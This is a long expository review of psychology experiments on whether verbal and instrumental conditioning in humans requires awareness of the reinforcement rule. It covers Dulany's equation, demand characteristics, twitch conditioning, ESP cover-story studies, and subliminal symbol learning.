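The bottom row looks as if the murmur strengthened a habit a little at a time. But if we number the blocks relative to the one in which each speaker caught on, the average is 4 in every earlier block and 12 from that block on. We can do this because DeNike's method identifies the block in which each speaker caught on.

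*Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* also tested whether reinforcement strengthens a response gradually, by varying how many reinforced trials people had. Those who had more trials performed no better than those who had fewer, and were no more likely to become aware. If each "good" had strengthened the response a little, people who had more trials should have used the reinforced pronouns more often.

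But a sudden jump doesn't prove that someone has worked out a rule, because rats can change suddenly too, and few people would say that a rat works out rules. Verplanck, who was on the other side of the dispute, also thought that conditioning was sudden and that averages hid this. He pointed out that once a rat has pressed a bar and heard food drop, it usually presses again about as quickly as it will after 10 or 100 rewards.

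DeNike's evidence is therefore mainly about timing, and it is only precise to within a block. Suppose the experimenter is reinforcing the names of tools, and Alan says "hammer" as the fifth word of a block of 25. Without thinking about it, he goes on to name more tools and hears a murmur after each one. At the twentieth word he realises that the murmurs follow tools, and he writes this down at the end of the block. His record would look the same if he had worked out the rule at the fifth word and then followed it. DeNike's evidence does rule out a slow improvement over several blocks that the speaker notices only later, which a theory of gradual strengthening would predict.

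DeNike's result also conflicts with Postman and Jarrett's finding that people began to improve before they could state the principle. But DeNike's speakers were invited to write down any thoughts, which may have caught half-formed ideas that a request for the principle would miss. Writing regularly about the experiment may also have led them to look for a rule sooner than they otherwise would have.

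### Dulany's equation

Knowing the rule is not enough to explain why people follow it. Don Dulany, who had found speakers using the wrong rule in Greenspoon's task, developed a theory of what else is needed. McPhee (1975), in *A Reconceptualized Model of Message-Attitude-Behavior Relationships*, sets out the final version, from 1968. Dulany held that speakers consciously control their "conditioned" responses and can report their reasons for them. In his theory, the reasons are six thoughts, which he measured by asking people about them during the task.

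| Symbol | Meaning | What a speaker on Taffel's task might think |
|---|---|---|
| RHd | Hypothesis about the distribution of reinforcement | "He says 'good' after sentences with 'I'." |
| RHs | Hypothesis about the significance of the reinforcer | "'Good' means I did what I was supposed to do." |
| BH | Behavioural hypothesis | "I am supposed to use 'I'." |
| RSv | Subjective value of the reinforcer | "It is pleasant to hear 'good'." |
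| MC | Motivation to comply | "I want to do what I am supposed to do." |
| BI | Behavioural intention | "I am trying to use 'I'." |

Two equations connect them:

BH = w0(RHd × RHs)

BI = w1(RHd × RSv) + w2(BH × MC)

The three w's are weights, estimated from people's answers, that set how much each product counts. According to the first equation, a speaker concludes that he is supposed to say "I" if he thinks that "good" follows "I" and that "good" means he has done the right thing. According to the second, he may try to say "I" because he enjoys hearing "good" or because he wants to do what is expected of him. He will say "I" if he is able to carry out that intention.

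In this invented example, each thought gets a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means the speaker has no view or doesn't care, and the weights are w0 = 1, w1 = 0.4 and w2 = 0.6. Nora is certain that "good" follows "I" (RHd = 1) and that "good" means she has done the right thing (RHs = 1), so BH = 1 × (1 × 1) = 1. She finds "good" mildly pleasant (RSv = 0.5) and is eager to do what is expected (MC = 1). Her intention is 0.4 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.6 × (1 × 1) = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so she tries hard to use "I".

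Leo knows everything that Nora knows and enjoys "good" as much as she does, but he doesn't care what the experimenter wants (MC = 0), so his second term is zero and his intention is only 0.2. If he disliked being steered (MC = −1), his intention would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and he would avoid "I". An interviewer would correctly classify both Nora and Leo as aware, and would be puzzled that only one of them showed conditioning.

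The equations also cover people who mistake approval for disapproval. If someone thinks "mm-hmm" means he has said the wrong thing, RHs is negative. He concludes that he should avoid the reinforced words, and he avoids them if he wants to comply. Some of Mandler and Kaplan's speakers seem to have done this.

If a speaker has no idea what "good" follows, his RHd is zero, so the first term of his intention is zero however much he enjoys praise. His BH is also zero, so the second term is zero however much he wants to please. By multiplying the factors within each term rather than adding them, the theory builds in the cognitive position that approval cannot give a person any intention to repeat a response until he has a hypothesis about what earns approval. His hypothesis can differ from the experimenter's as long as the two are correlated.

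McPhee reports that the components of the theory accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in people's intentions in Dulany's 1968 experiment. That is a very good fit for a psychological theory, but the intentions were self-reported too. Someone who has just said that he knows what the experimenter wants and is happy to provide it is unlikely to say next that he isn't trying to. He may also have noticed that he keeps saying "I" and concluded that he must be doing it on purpose. The figure is better evidence for the theory's account of how these thoughts fit together than for its claim that they come before the behaviour.

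Martin Fishbein adapted the theory for research on attitudes, using it to predict what people intend to do in everyday life. McPhee tried another adaptation on students who were deciding whether to go to a public lecture. It explained only about a quarter to a third of the variance in their intentions. It left out some of the students' reasons, such as a possible clash with something else on the timetable. The theory works better for volunteers making up sentences from cards, probably because they have nothing else to do and only one person to please.

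### Knowing the rule and knowing what is wanted

Dulany's theory separates the belief that approval follows a response from the belief that one is supposed to make the response. Monte Page tested a similar distinction in experiments that did not use approval. He started from Martin Orne's 1962 idea that an experiment is a social occasion. According to Orne, participants look for cues to what the experimenter hopes to find, known as demand characteristics, and many then help the experimenter find it.

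In *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment* (Page, 1969), 288 psychology students watched nonsense syllables appear on a screen and repeated a word that the experimenter spoke after each one. Pleasant words always followed one syllable, such as "yof", and unpleasant words always followed another, such as "wuh". The students then rated the syllables from pleasant to unpleasant. Arthur and Carolyn Staats, who invented the procedure, believed that the feeling attached to the words would transfer to the syllables without the students noticing. Subtracting one rating from the other gives a score from −6 to 6, where 6 is the most "conditioning" possible.

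Page used a long questionnaire to ask students about two kinds of awareness. A student had contingency awareness if he had noticed during the task which syllable went with the pleasant words. He had demand awareness if he had also realised, before marking the scales, how the experimenter expected him to mark them.

| What the students knew | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither the pairing nor what was expected | −0.02 |
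| The pairing only (18 students) | 0.11 |
| The pairing and what was expected | 4.6 |

The middle row matters most, because these students knew that "yof" went with words like "beautiful" and yet their ratings of it hardly moved. Evidently neither knowledge of the rule nor 18 pairings with pleasant words were enough to change them. The few students who realised what was expected and said they had resisted showed no conditioning either.

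The ratings look like deliberate compliance rather than a change in feeling. More than half of the students who knew what was expected and went along with it scored the full 6, compared with only two of the 195 unaware students. If the words had changed how people felt, most people's ratings would presumably have shifted a little. In an earlier study of Page's that used names, a woman marked "Bill" as bad for the purposes of the experiment, although she said "that's my husband's name" and she didn't dislike it.

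Page also tested half the students in the first two weeks of the semester and the other half eleven weeks later. The later group had by then heard many psychology lectures, and only 10 of its 144 students did not know what conditioning was, compared with 75 in the early group. The average score was 0.94 for the early group and 1.80 for the later one, though automatic conditioning should not work better on people who have heard the lectures.

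There are two reasons for caution. First, the students filled in the questionnaire after the ratings, so a student who had rated "yof" extremely pleasant may have said "I thought you wanted me to" just to explain the rating. Page asked when each student had realised what was expected, but that also relied on memory. Second, Insko and Oakes had used a shorter oral questionnaire and found that awareness of what was expected explained nothing beyond awareness of the pairing. Page blamed their scoring, which treated awareness of what was expected as a matter of degree, when he thought people either had it or didn't. He left the disagreement to later experiments.

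In 1972 Page turned to verbal conditioning, where the cues are much less subtle than in the syllable experiment. An experimenter who says "good" after some sentences and not others comes close to giving an instruction. The argument applies less well to Verplanck's conversations, because the speakers did not know they were in an experiment.

### Can approval strengthen a rule?

Verplanck thought the search for awareness had reached a dead end. Researchers who said people had to be aware to learn seldom explained how awareness could make anyone say a plural noun. He suggested treating a rule that a person states aloud as behaviour in itself. An experimenter could then reinforce the statement, stop reinforcing it, and see what happens to it and to the acts it is supposed to guide.

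To find out what people do when nothing they try works, Verplanck had them state a rule before placing each picture card in one of two piles, and told them "wrong" every time. They took longer and longer to think of a new rule, and the rules became odder. His favourite was "can be used to carry opium". Finally they gave up and said their minds were blank. Very few ever worked out that he would say "wrong" whatever rule they gave.

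In another demonstration, Verplanck reinforced four rules one after another, five times each, and then began reinforcing correct placements according to a different rule. People eventually placed every card correctly, but the rules they stated closely resembled the original four. If they had been following those rules, they should have made mistakes. He gave no figures for this. Also, a person concentrating on the cards may repeat an old rule because he has to say something.

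The card-sorting experiment that he ran with Stuart Oskamp had better controls. Zlotowski (1958), in *Hypothesis Behavior and an Attempt to Extinguish It in a Learning Situation*, reports that the participants were 30 Stanford undergraduates, and that all those who heard "right" for stating the rule stated it more often than they followed it. Students who heard "right" for correct placement sorted better than their stated rules seemed to allow. A third group, who also heard "right" for correct placement but never had to state a rule, placed 71.2 per cent of the cards correctly, compared with 71.8 per cent for those who stated one. Having to state a rule therefore made almost no difference to the sorting.

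Verplanck concluded that approval can strengthen a stated rule and the behaviour it describes separately. If so, we can't conclude from a correct answer in an interview that a person's speech changed because they had worked out the rule. Approval may have strengthened the answer as well as the speech.

Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963, got similar figures, and gave two ordinary explanations for them. Hislop (1967) reviews their argument in *Verbal Control and the Descriptive Completeness of Rules in Concept-Identification Tasks*. First, nearly half of the cards were ambiguous. For example, a picture of a girl holding a kitten could count as one object or two. A student might therefore state the rule, follow it faithfully, and still put the card on what the experimenter considered the wrong side.

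Suppose 45 cards in every 100 were ambiguous, and the student and the experimenter disagreed about half of those. A student who followed the rule perfectly would then misplace 22 or 23 cards in every 100. The students who heard "right" for stating the rule misplaced 23.2 per cent. They also couldn't find out how the experimenter saw the ambiguous cards, because he said "right" or "wrong" about the rule and not about the placement. They heard "right" on 43.9 per cent of the trials on which they misplaced a card.

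Dulany and O'Connell also argued that Verplanck had ignored lucky guesses, which could explain how well students sorted when they stated the rule on fewer than half the trials. Guessing could also explain the result of Rilling's 1962 replication, in which people placed 72.8 per cent correctly and stated a workable rule on 57.1 per cent of trials. Following the rule on those trials and guessing on the others would have given about 79 per cent.

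However, these two explanations are hard to reconcile. If ambiguous cards made even students who always followed the rule misplace 22 or 23 per cent, then students who followed it on 48.4 per cent of trials and guessed on the rest should have placed only about 63 per cent correctly, but they placed 71.8 per cent correctly. They may have learned from "right" and "wrong" how the experimenter saw the ambiguous cards, or used something on the cards that they did not mention.

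A gap of this kind remained in Dulany and O'Connell's own data. After their corrections, people placed 73.7 per cent of the cards correctly, while the rules people stated predicted 62.7 per cent. Dulany and O'Connell attributed the difference to chance because it was not statistically significant. Hislop objected that their test was weak and their sample small, so they might well have missed a real difference of 11 points.

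### Fast sorting and incomplete rules

The rule a person stated nearly always matched where he put the card, and Dulany and O'Connell had argued from this that people's rules controlled their sorting. Hislop also objected that someone who has already seen the card can decide where it goes and then make up a rule to fit. He could say "Dogs go on the left" while putting a dog on the left for some other reason. Other experimenters had also encouraged people to rely on rules, in one case by telling them that the aim was to discover the rule and that they would make no mistakes once they had it.

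In his own experiment, Hislop made it harder to rely on rules. He showed 31 students cards with pictures of cartoon animals and had them sort each card by pressing one of two buttons as fast as they could. A card belonged in category B if it showed two or more animals of the same species, and in A otherwise. After each choice he told the student whether it was right, and then asked for the rule. He had checked for ambiguous cards beforehand by giving the rule to six graduate students, who made two mistakes in 600 attempts.

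For each rule a student stated, Hislop worked out how many cards it would have sorted correctly. The rule "cards with one or more dogs go in A", for example, would have sorted 41 of the 100 cards correctly. Twenty-two students eventually got eight cards in a row right. In a carefully selected set of trials from before that point, they had placed 72.2 per cent of the cards correctly, but their rules predicted only 58.9 per cent. A calculation more favourable to the rules raised the prediction to 62.5 per cent, still significantly below the students' actual score. The nine students who never got eight in a row placed about as many cards correctly as their rules predicted.

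So the successful students were using something their stated rules left out, even though those rules agreed with their placements on about 98 per cent of trials. When a rule and a placement disagreed, the placement was right nine times out of ten.

This result shows that people's stated rules don't always include everything that guides their choices, as Dulany and O'Connell claimed they do. But it doesn't show that the missing part was unconscious. A student in a hurry might have thought "lots of dogs" and said "dogs". He also already knew whether his choice had been right, so he might have given a reason that sounded better than the one he had used. In a second experiment, students who had to state the rule before placing each card sorted no better than their rules predicted. The order also matters for conditioned speech, because interviewers usually ask people to explain what they said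 well after they said it.

### Telling people in advance

Greenspoon had objected that conditioning might produce awareness, rather than awareness producing conditioning. *Verbal Conditioning Awareness and Intelligence* cites a 1967 article by Krasner on a group of investigators who also treated awareness as a product of the experiment. Speakers could become aware without prompting from an interviewer, because those who happen to say more of the reinforced words hear more murmurs and have more chances to notice what those words have in common. DeNike's method would miss this sequence if it happened within a single block.

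Awareness and improvement might also have a common cause. In a 1964 experiment by Lanyon, only the aware speakers showed conditioning, but the task was probably difficult, so those speakers may have been more intelligent. Willingness to cooperate could also explain both, because a person who wants the experiment to succeed will look harder for the rule and try harder to follow it.

One way to separate these possibilities is to tell some people the rule and see what they do. Richman, Riddle and colleagues did this with 80 students in *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning* (1970). Each student sat down outside the laboratory next to someone who seemed to be another volunteer. This person only made small talk with half of the students, but told the other half that the experimenter seemed to want sentences with "I" or "we", that he was probably anxious to get the right results,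 and that they had better not mention having been told. All 80 then did Taffel's sentence task.

In the first 20 sentences, before the experimenter had said "good", the informed students began about three more sentences with "I" or "we" than the uninformed students did. The knowledge clearly came before this difference, because the researchers had chosen at random which students to inform. When the experimenter began saying "good", both groups used the two pronouns more and more, and they no longer differed reliably. When he stopped, both groups used the pronouns less.

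Levy had tried a similar experiment in 1967 with 32 people, and told them that the first 20 sentences were only a test. His informed volunteers used the pronouns no more than the others at the start, but used them more once the reinforcement began. People who were merely responding to approval would have had no reason to time their improvement this way.

Richman and colleagues inferred that the usual curves reflect people's choices, not an automatic effect of approval. Their experiment shows that knowledge and goodwill can produce such a curve. It doesn't rule out other causes, since two groups may reach the same level for different reasons. It is also a little odd that the informed students used "I" and "we" less after the experimenter fell silent, since they had been told what he wanted and nobody had told them that he had stopped wanting it. They may have been trying to be helpful and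 taken his silence to mean that he no longer wanted it, or they may have grown bored.

In a long interview afterwards, of the type that Spielberger recommended, 11 of the 40 informed students did not report the rule, compared with 14 of the 40 who had heard only small talk. Richman and colleagues thought that the 30 sentences without reinforcement might have made the students forget the rule, or that the students might have had some motive for keeping quiet. One obvious motive is that the stranger had asked them not to give him or her away. Whatever the reason, the interviewer classified those 11 as unaware even though they had heard the rule within the hour, so any improvement they made would have counted as conditioning without awareness.

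Informed volunteers can choose their pronouns, but knowledge also seems to affect a response that people don't normally choose. *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* describes an experiment in which a puff of air to the eye followed one picture and not another. Many people didn't notice the connection, and they didn't learn to blink selectively at the picture that came before the puff, even though the task made them attend to both pictures. Telling people about the connection greatly increased both their awareness and their selective blinking. This is better evidence of cause than interviews, because the experimenters changed what people knew and the blinking changed with it. However, a blink is still partly voluntary, and blinking before a puff of air protects the eye, while saying "I" has no such protective effect.

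The opposite test is to make the rule harder to work out. Dixon and Oakes did this in 1965 by having people name colours between the trials of a verbal conditioning task. If speakers improve only by forming a hypothesis about the rule, this distraction should slow their improvement. Hislop reports that naming colours made people less able to state the rule but did not reduce their conditioning. This is the most direct evidence against the cognitive account. But Dixon and Oakes asked about the rule only after the last trial, so naming colours may have made people forget a rule they had noticed and used during the trials.

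## Is there conditioning that people cannot report?

In 1972 William Brewer, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, gave everyone in his department a manuscript arguing that there is no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans. In the accompanying letter, *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, Brewer (1972) explains that he meant unconscious, automatic conditioning. In his view, people in conditioning experiments change their behaviour because of what they notice and come to expect, and no theory that leaves this out can explain the results. The manuscript became his 1974 review, and he later recalled that it had made his tenure decision very close.

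The experiments on speech supported Brewer. DeNike's speakers improved when they wrote down the rule, and students whom Richman and colleagues had told about the rule began using it before anyone said "good". But one sound counterexample would refute a claim that something never happens, and Brewer asked his colleagues for references on either side.

To show conditioning without awareness, experimenters need a person whose behavior changes because of reinforcement but who really doesn't know the rule. They have tried to do this by reinforcing movements that people can't feel, by misleading people about the task, and by showing signals too briefly for people to see.

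### A twitch too small to feel

Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959), in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects*, studied a response that people could not report because they did not notice making it. Each person listened to music through earphones while electrodes on the left hand detected tiny thumb twitches. The experimenter watched a meter and chose a size of twitch that occurred no more than once every minute or two.

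After recording the operant level for ten minutes, he played a loud hum over the music. Whenever he saw a twitch of the chosen size, he pressed a key that stopped the hum for 15 seconds or, if it had already stopped, kept it off for another 15. Someone who twitched once a minute would have heard the hum for 45 seconds of every minute. To silence it completely, they had to twitch at least every 15 seconds.

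Twelve people, in four groups of three, went through an hour of this. The groups differed in what the experimenters had told them.

| What people knew | What happened to the twitch |
|---|---|
| Nothing. They thought the study was about noise and bodily tension. | It became more frequent in all three. |
| Some invisible response would stop the hum. | It became more frequent in all three. |
| The response was a tiny twitch of the left thumb. | It became more frequent in one of the three. |
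| The same, and they could watch a meter for the first half hour. | It became more frequent in all three, who earned far more silence than anyone else. |

The people who knew nothing thought they had been passive victims of the noise, and seemed astounded to learn that they had controlled it. In the second group, two people soon gave up looking for the response. The third thought he had found it. He made subtle rowing movements with both hands, wriggled his ankles, moved his jaw slightly to the left, breathed out and waited. If his thumb tended to twitch while he was rowing, his rule was a correlated hypothesis, meaning that it was wrong but following it still stopped the noise.

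The two people who failed are the hardest to explain with Dulany's theory that people act on what they believe will bring the reinforcer. They knew the rule and tried to follow it, but they made so many deliberate thumb movements that the small twitch could hardly occur. Knowing the rule hindered them, so it is hard to see how unreported knowledge of it could have helped the people in the first group.

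But the experiment lacked an important control, because the twitch stopped the hum in every group. A loud hum may make people tense, and tense people may twitch more even if twitching does nothing. The experimenters could have tested this by pairing each person with someone who heard the hum at the same moments but whose twitches didn't stop it.

The last part of the session partly makes up for this. For ten minutes the hum played continuously and twitches had no effect. According to *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a 2025 blog post from the behaviour analysts' association ABAI, the first group twitched less during this period. If the hum had caused the twitching, playing it for ten minutes should have kept the rate up.

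Núñez and de Vicente (2004), in *Unconscious Learning. Conditioning to Subliminal Visual Stimuli*, raise another objection to experiments of this kind. People notice the reinforcer and may consciously react to it in a way that affects the response they don't notice. For example, a man might find that the hum tends to stop when he tenses his forearm, and keep tensing it. He might still tell an interviewer that he had done nothing, because he didn't think tensing his arm counted as doing something.

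The study was also very small. It began with 24 people, but the experimenters lost half the records because equipment failed, stray signals spoiled the readings or people would not sit still. The person pressing the key judged the twitches by eye and knew when they were supposed to increase.

A later experiment bears on how far we can trust what people say about such responses. In Hefferline and Perera's *Proprioceptive Discrimination of a Covert Operant without Its Observation by the Subject* (1963), a tiny thumb twitch set off a tone, and the tone was the signal to press a key. After several sessions, the experimenters gradually turned the tone down until it was silent. The person kept pressing the key after each twitch, and sincerely but wrongly explained that he could still hear the tone.

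### Speaking louder without knowing it

Unlike a tiny twitch, the loudness of a person's voice is easy to notice, but people seldom attend to it. Lieberman, Sunnucks and Kirk (1998), in *Reinforcement without awareness: I. Voice level*, told people they were in a study of extrasensory perception. On each trial, they had to say which of two words the experimenter was thinking of. They were told they had succeeded based on how loudly they spoke. In both experiments, the reinforced responses became significantly more likely over the trials, and people reported no connection between the results and their own behaviour.

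The cover story helps in two ways. People who seem to guess right in a test of telepathy can credit luck or talent, so they have no reason to look for a rule. Participants who want to help the experimenter will try harder to read his mind, which has nothing to do with speaking at a particular volume. In Taffel's task, by contrast, a helpful person only had to notice which pronoun came before "good".

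However, experiments that used false expectations have not always found learning without awareness. Núñez and de Vicente mention one by Svartdal and Mortensen (1993) that did and one by Shanks and Dickinson (1991) that did not. They also report the objection that a person's false idea of the task may itself help him predict the reinforcer.

The loudness experiments may have had this problem. Suppose loud answers count as correct, and Peter says "river" loudly because he has a strong hunch about it. He hears that he was right and decides to trust his strong hunches. If he then makes himself feel sure of each answer, he will probably speak louder too. His rule is about hunches, so he would truthfully say he had noticed nothing about his voice. Nobody has shown that people in these experiments thought this way, but a telepathy test encourages people to pay attention to how confident they feel.

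On balance, the evidence suggests that small movements and loudness of voice can be conditioned without people being able to report it. The twitch experiment makes it especially unlikely that people were secretly following the rule, since even those who were told about the twitch could not make one that small on purpose. A larger version with partners who had no control over the hum would make the case much stronger. But neither experiment reinforced a choice of words, which is what Greenspoon claimed to have changed.

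### Conditioning the experimenter

Speakers in verbal conditioning experiments know that a psychologist is studying them, which may be enough to make them look for a rule. Rosenfeld and Baer (1970), in *Unbiased and unnoticed verbal conditioning*, avoided this by telling participants that they were the ones running the experiment. Rosenfeld and Baer had first tried the idea in an interview the year before.

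In the 1969 version, the interviewer believed that his job was to get another person to make a certain movement more often. That person was really the experimenter, who used the movement to reinforce one of the interviewer's own phrases. Suppose the interviewer wants her to touch her ear, and he keeps her talking with either "go on" or "I see". She touches her ear only after "go on", so he says it more and more, while believing that he is conditioning her. She then switches to touching her ear only after "I see".

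The real experimenter reversed the relative frequency of the interviewer's two prompts seven times. A gradual drift in his speech would not explain this, because the drift would have had to change direction each time she changed the rule. The reversals also make a correlated hypothesis less likely. If the interviewer believed that a warm tone worked, and said "go on" more warmly than "I see", that belief would be useful only until the next switch.

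The researchers questioned the interviewer repeatedly during the session. He showed no awareness that his speech was changing and attributed his varying success to irrelevant factors. Frequent questions can make people aware of a rule, so his continued ignorance is stronger evidence than a single interview at the end would have been.

However, the method did not work equally well on everyone. The person touching her ear also knew which phrase was supposed to become more frequent, so she could have encouraged it in other ways, as Rosenthal's experimenters seem to have encouraged the ratings they expected.

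Rosenfeld and Baer dealt with this in 1970 by replacing her with a tape recorder. People who thought they were experimenters spoke over an intercom to someone who was supposedly learning to pronounce nouns fluently. They asked for one noun at a time and awarded points for fluent speech. The voice they heard was a recording with two tracks, one fluent and one halting. A fluent noun could therefore reward a person for asking in a particular way, and the recording couldn't also signal approval by smiling or leaning forward. Rosenfeld and Baer concluded that they had conditioned people's speech without bias and without their noticing.

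People in these experiments were trying to influence someone else, and the reinforcer was apparent success. They resemble a salesman who falls into certain phrases because customers who hear them tend to buy, and who may never notice the phrases. The experiments are good evidence that this can happen to some people, but they provide little evidence about how common it is or whether a listener's approval would work as well as success.

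### Words with double letters

*Reinforcement without awareness: II. Word class* (Lieberman and colleagues, 1998) is the closest modern repetition of Greenspoon's experiment. It used the same telepathy story as the loudness experiments, with people choosing which of two words the experimenter was thinking of. This time, the correct word was always the one with a double letter.

These invented pairs show what such a task is like.

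| Pair | Choice that earns approval |
|---|---|
| summer, winter | summer |
| parcel, letter | letter |
| coffee, orange | coffee |
| silver, copper | copper |

Most people trying to read someone's mind will think about what the words mean, but the correct words in the right-hand column share no meaning. The rule is simple and visible, but it concerns something people seldom look for.

Dulany's explanation of Greenspoon's result was that speakers stayed with a category of words that had brought approval. This experiment also rules out that strategy, because the experimenter supplies both words. Someone who has just heard that "copper" was right can't go on to list other metals, and looking out for metals won't help him choose between "summer" and "winter".

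Lieberman and colleagues found learning without awareness in three experiments, whereas Wallach and Henle found no effect of reward under a similar cover story. The difference may be explained by Wallach and Henle's warning that an answer that was right once might not be right again. People can easily act on that warning when deciding whether to repeat a particular word, but they can't deliberately avoid choosing double letters again if they don't know that they are doing so.

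*Use of an ESP cover story facilitates reinforcement without awareness* (Bizo and Sweeney, 2005) repeated the task at a different laboratory with three groups. One group received approval for choosing words with a double letter, and another for choosing words without one. A control group received approval in a random order unrelated to its choices. By the end, the first two groups each chose the reinforced kind of word significantly more often than the other kind, while the control group chose both equally often. Nobody reported the rule in a questionnaire afterwards.

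Testing both rules in the same experiment is useful because people might already prefer words with double letters, perhaps because those words are more familiar. That preference could explain a rise in double-letter choices in the first group, but not a rise in the opposite choice in the second. The control group shows that occasional approval does not by itself make people choose either kind of word more often.

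Bizo and Sweeney also avoided the problem of regression to the mean that Shanks described, because nobody in their experiment reported the rule and so they did not have to select the unaware people. They still relied on the questionnaire to detect whatever people knew.

A participant may have had an idea that he didn't think worth mentioning. Perhaps he had come to favour words that "looked right", or words with a clipped sound. In English, a double consonant often follows a short vowel, as in "summer" and "letter", so a preference for clipped words could have earned some approval. People in the second group could have succeeded by avoiding such words. How well this worked would depend on the word lists, and it would fail with "sleep" or "moon". But a participant who used such an idea would still have consciously learned something that helped him, which is what matters under Shanks and St.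 John's information criterion.

A test that would answer this critic is hard to design. Asking people which word in a new pair the experimenter would choose is a very sensitive test, but they could pick the word with double letters out of the habit the experiment created. A list of possible rules, such as "longer words", "words with double letters" and "pleasant words", would help those who had an idea but couldn't express it. Even then, a person might remember choosing "coffee", "letter" and "summer" and work out the rule during the test, as Greenspoon thought some speakers did in long interviews.

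Lieberman and colleagues also found that people did not learn when the experimenters encouraged them to test irrelevant hypotheses or when participants sat in an uncomfortable chair. The researchers speculated that this kind of learning requires people to relax.

The effect of irrelevant hypotheses fits the cognitive account too. If people normally succeed by forming a vague conscious idea about the words, giving them something else to think about could prevent that. The effect of the uncomfortable chair is harder to explain this way, since discomfort doesn't suggest any wrong rules, though it may make people pay less attention. Either way, the result is a problem for the idea that reinforcement strengthens whatever it follows, regardless of what the person is thinking. Naming colours between trials had not reduced conditioning in Dixon and Oakes's experiment, so the effect of a distraction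 may depend on whether it fills the time between choices or changes how people make them.

Conditioning that people cannot report therefore probably occurs with choices between words. Two laboratories have found it in a task that prevents the mistake most likely to have produced Greenspoon's result. But the people in it were trying to guess correctly, and approval meant they had succeeded. They also had no reason to prefer "summer" to "winter". Someone asked about his university's policies usually has reasons for his answer, and is likely to notice if his answer changes.

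### Symbols that people could not see

People in the double-letter experiments saw every word clearly but missed the rule. A stricter way to keep someone from learning a rule consciously is to hide part of it. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, did this by flashing abstract symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds between other patterns, which made the symbols very hard to see.

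Twenty people took part. After each flash, they chose between a safe response, which won nothing, and a risky one, which could win £1, lose £1 or make no difference. The result of the risky response depended on the hidden symbol, as the researchers told participants, advising them to follow their intuition. Anyone who guessed or always made the same response would, on average, break even.

People won an average of £7.50, and by the end they were making the better choice 63 per cent of the time. They improved for about the first half of the session and then levelled off. When the researchers finally showed them the symbols, they liked those that had led to wins more than those that had led to losses, though they said they had never seen any of them before.

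To test whether people could see the symbols, the researchers flashed two in succession and asked whether the two were different. People were right 48 per cent of the time, which is about chance. This test is better than asking people afterwards what they knew, since someone who can't tell two symbols apart can hardly know that one wins money and the other loses it.

Pessiglione and colleagues used a simple formula to show how people could learn without a rule. Each symbol has a value, which starts at zero and changes after every risky choice:

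new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected based on the value. With a learning rate of 0.3, a first win of £1 raises a symbol's value from 0 to 0.3. A second win raises it to 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.51. The learner becomes more willing to take the risk when that symbol appears, without representing a statement such as "this symbol wins". In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, followed the values and prediction errors that the formula produced.

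The weak point is that the symbols may have been visible on some trials. If a participant glimpsed the symbol on 26 of every 100 trials, knew by then what it meant, and guessed on the other 74, he would choose correctly on 26 + 37 = 63 trials, the same as the average at the end of the experiment.

His glimpses might not show up in the visibility test. If he has to glimpse both symbols to tell whether they differ, he will do so on only about 7 trials in 100. If he guessed on the rest, he would score about 53 per cent. The actual average was 48 per cent, with a margin of error of 3 points, which makes glimpses this frequent unlikely but doesn't quite exclude them.

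In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) returned to the task, setting the length of the flash for each person and using a more sensitive check of awareness on every trial. They found that people did not learn from symbols they had not consciously seen. In a thesis, Skora describes this kind of result as evidence that unconscious learning was absent, a stronger claim than that it was not detected.

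An earlier experiment, Mastropasqua and Turatto's *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (2015), found that people learned from symbols they could not see, but only if they were attending to the right part of the screen. When something briefly drew their attention elsewhere, they learned nothing. This could mean that attention is enough for learning without awareness, or that people who were looking in the right place sometimes glimpsed the symbols.

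More recent work has mostly supported Skora. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, found that even after people had learned what a symbol meant, they still needed to see it to respond correctly. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, reached the same conclusion about habits, which people often assume run without awareness. The papers share authors, however, so their results are not fully independent.

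*Subliminal determinants of cue-guided choice* reports contrary evidence about responding. A cue that people had already learned to associate with reward influenced their choices even when it appeared for only 16 milliseconds. It steered them towards rewards of a generally similar kind, but not reliably towards the particular reward it had been paired with. A hidden cue may make people want something good in general without helping them identify which response will get it.

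A reward can also affect people who don't notice the reward itself. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review mainly about animal sentience, describes a study in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they couldn't feel them. In another study, people squeezed a handgrip harder when a hidden image showed a larger sum of money. But the experimenters had already told them that squeezing harder would win more, so the image affected how hard they tried and did not teach them what to do.

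Current evidence suggests that people don't learn what to do from a signal they can't see. This has limited bearing on conversation, because a speaker hears both his own words and the murmur that follows them, but may not know the rule that connects the two. Someone who fails to learn from symbols he can't see could still come to choose double letters that he can see.

One reason hidden symbols are hard to learn from may be that instrumental learning requires a person to combine information over time and from different senses (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2023). The person has to connect a symbol, the response to it and a result that comes later. If the trace of a 33-millisecond flash fades before the result arrives, there is nothing left to connect the result to. A word the person has just said aloud is much easier to keep in mind.

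### Learning what goes with what

Psychologists have had a similar argument about Pavlovian conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one event follows another, as when a dog salivates at a bell because food usually follows. This differs from verbal conditioning because nothing the dog does brings the food. But if people could never learn even this without awareness, Brewer's position would look stronger.

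In 2009, Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond took a position close to Brewer's, arguing that people learn such connections by forming a conscious belief, like "the shock comes after the blue light". They also wrote that a demonstration of conditioning without awareness would be "highly damaging" to their view, as Greenwald and De Houwer (2017) recall in *Unconscious Conditioning*.

In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* (Weidemann and colleagues, 2016), people who missed the connection between a picture and a puff of air did not learn to blink selectively. This is evidence against the view of Larry Squire and his colleagues, who had concluded from other eyeblink experiments that people have a separate, unconscious way of learning.

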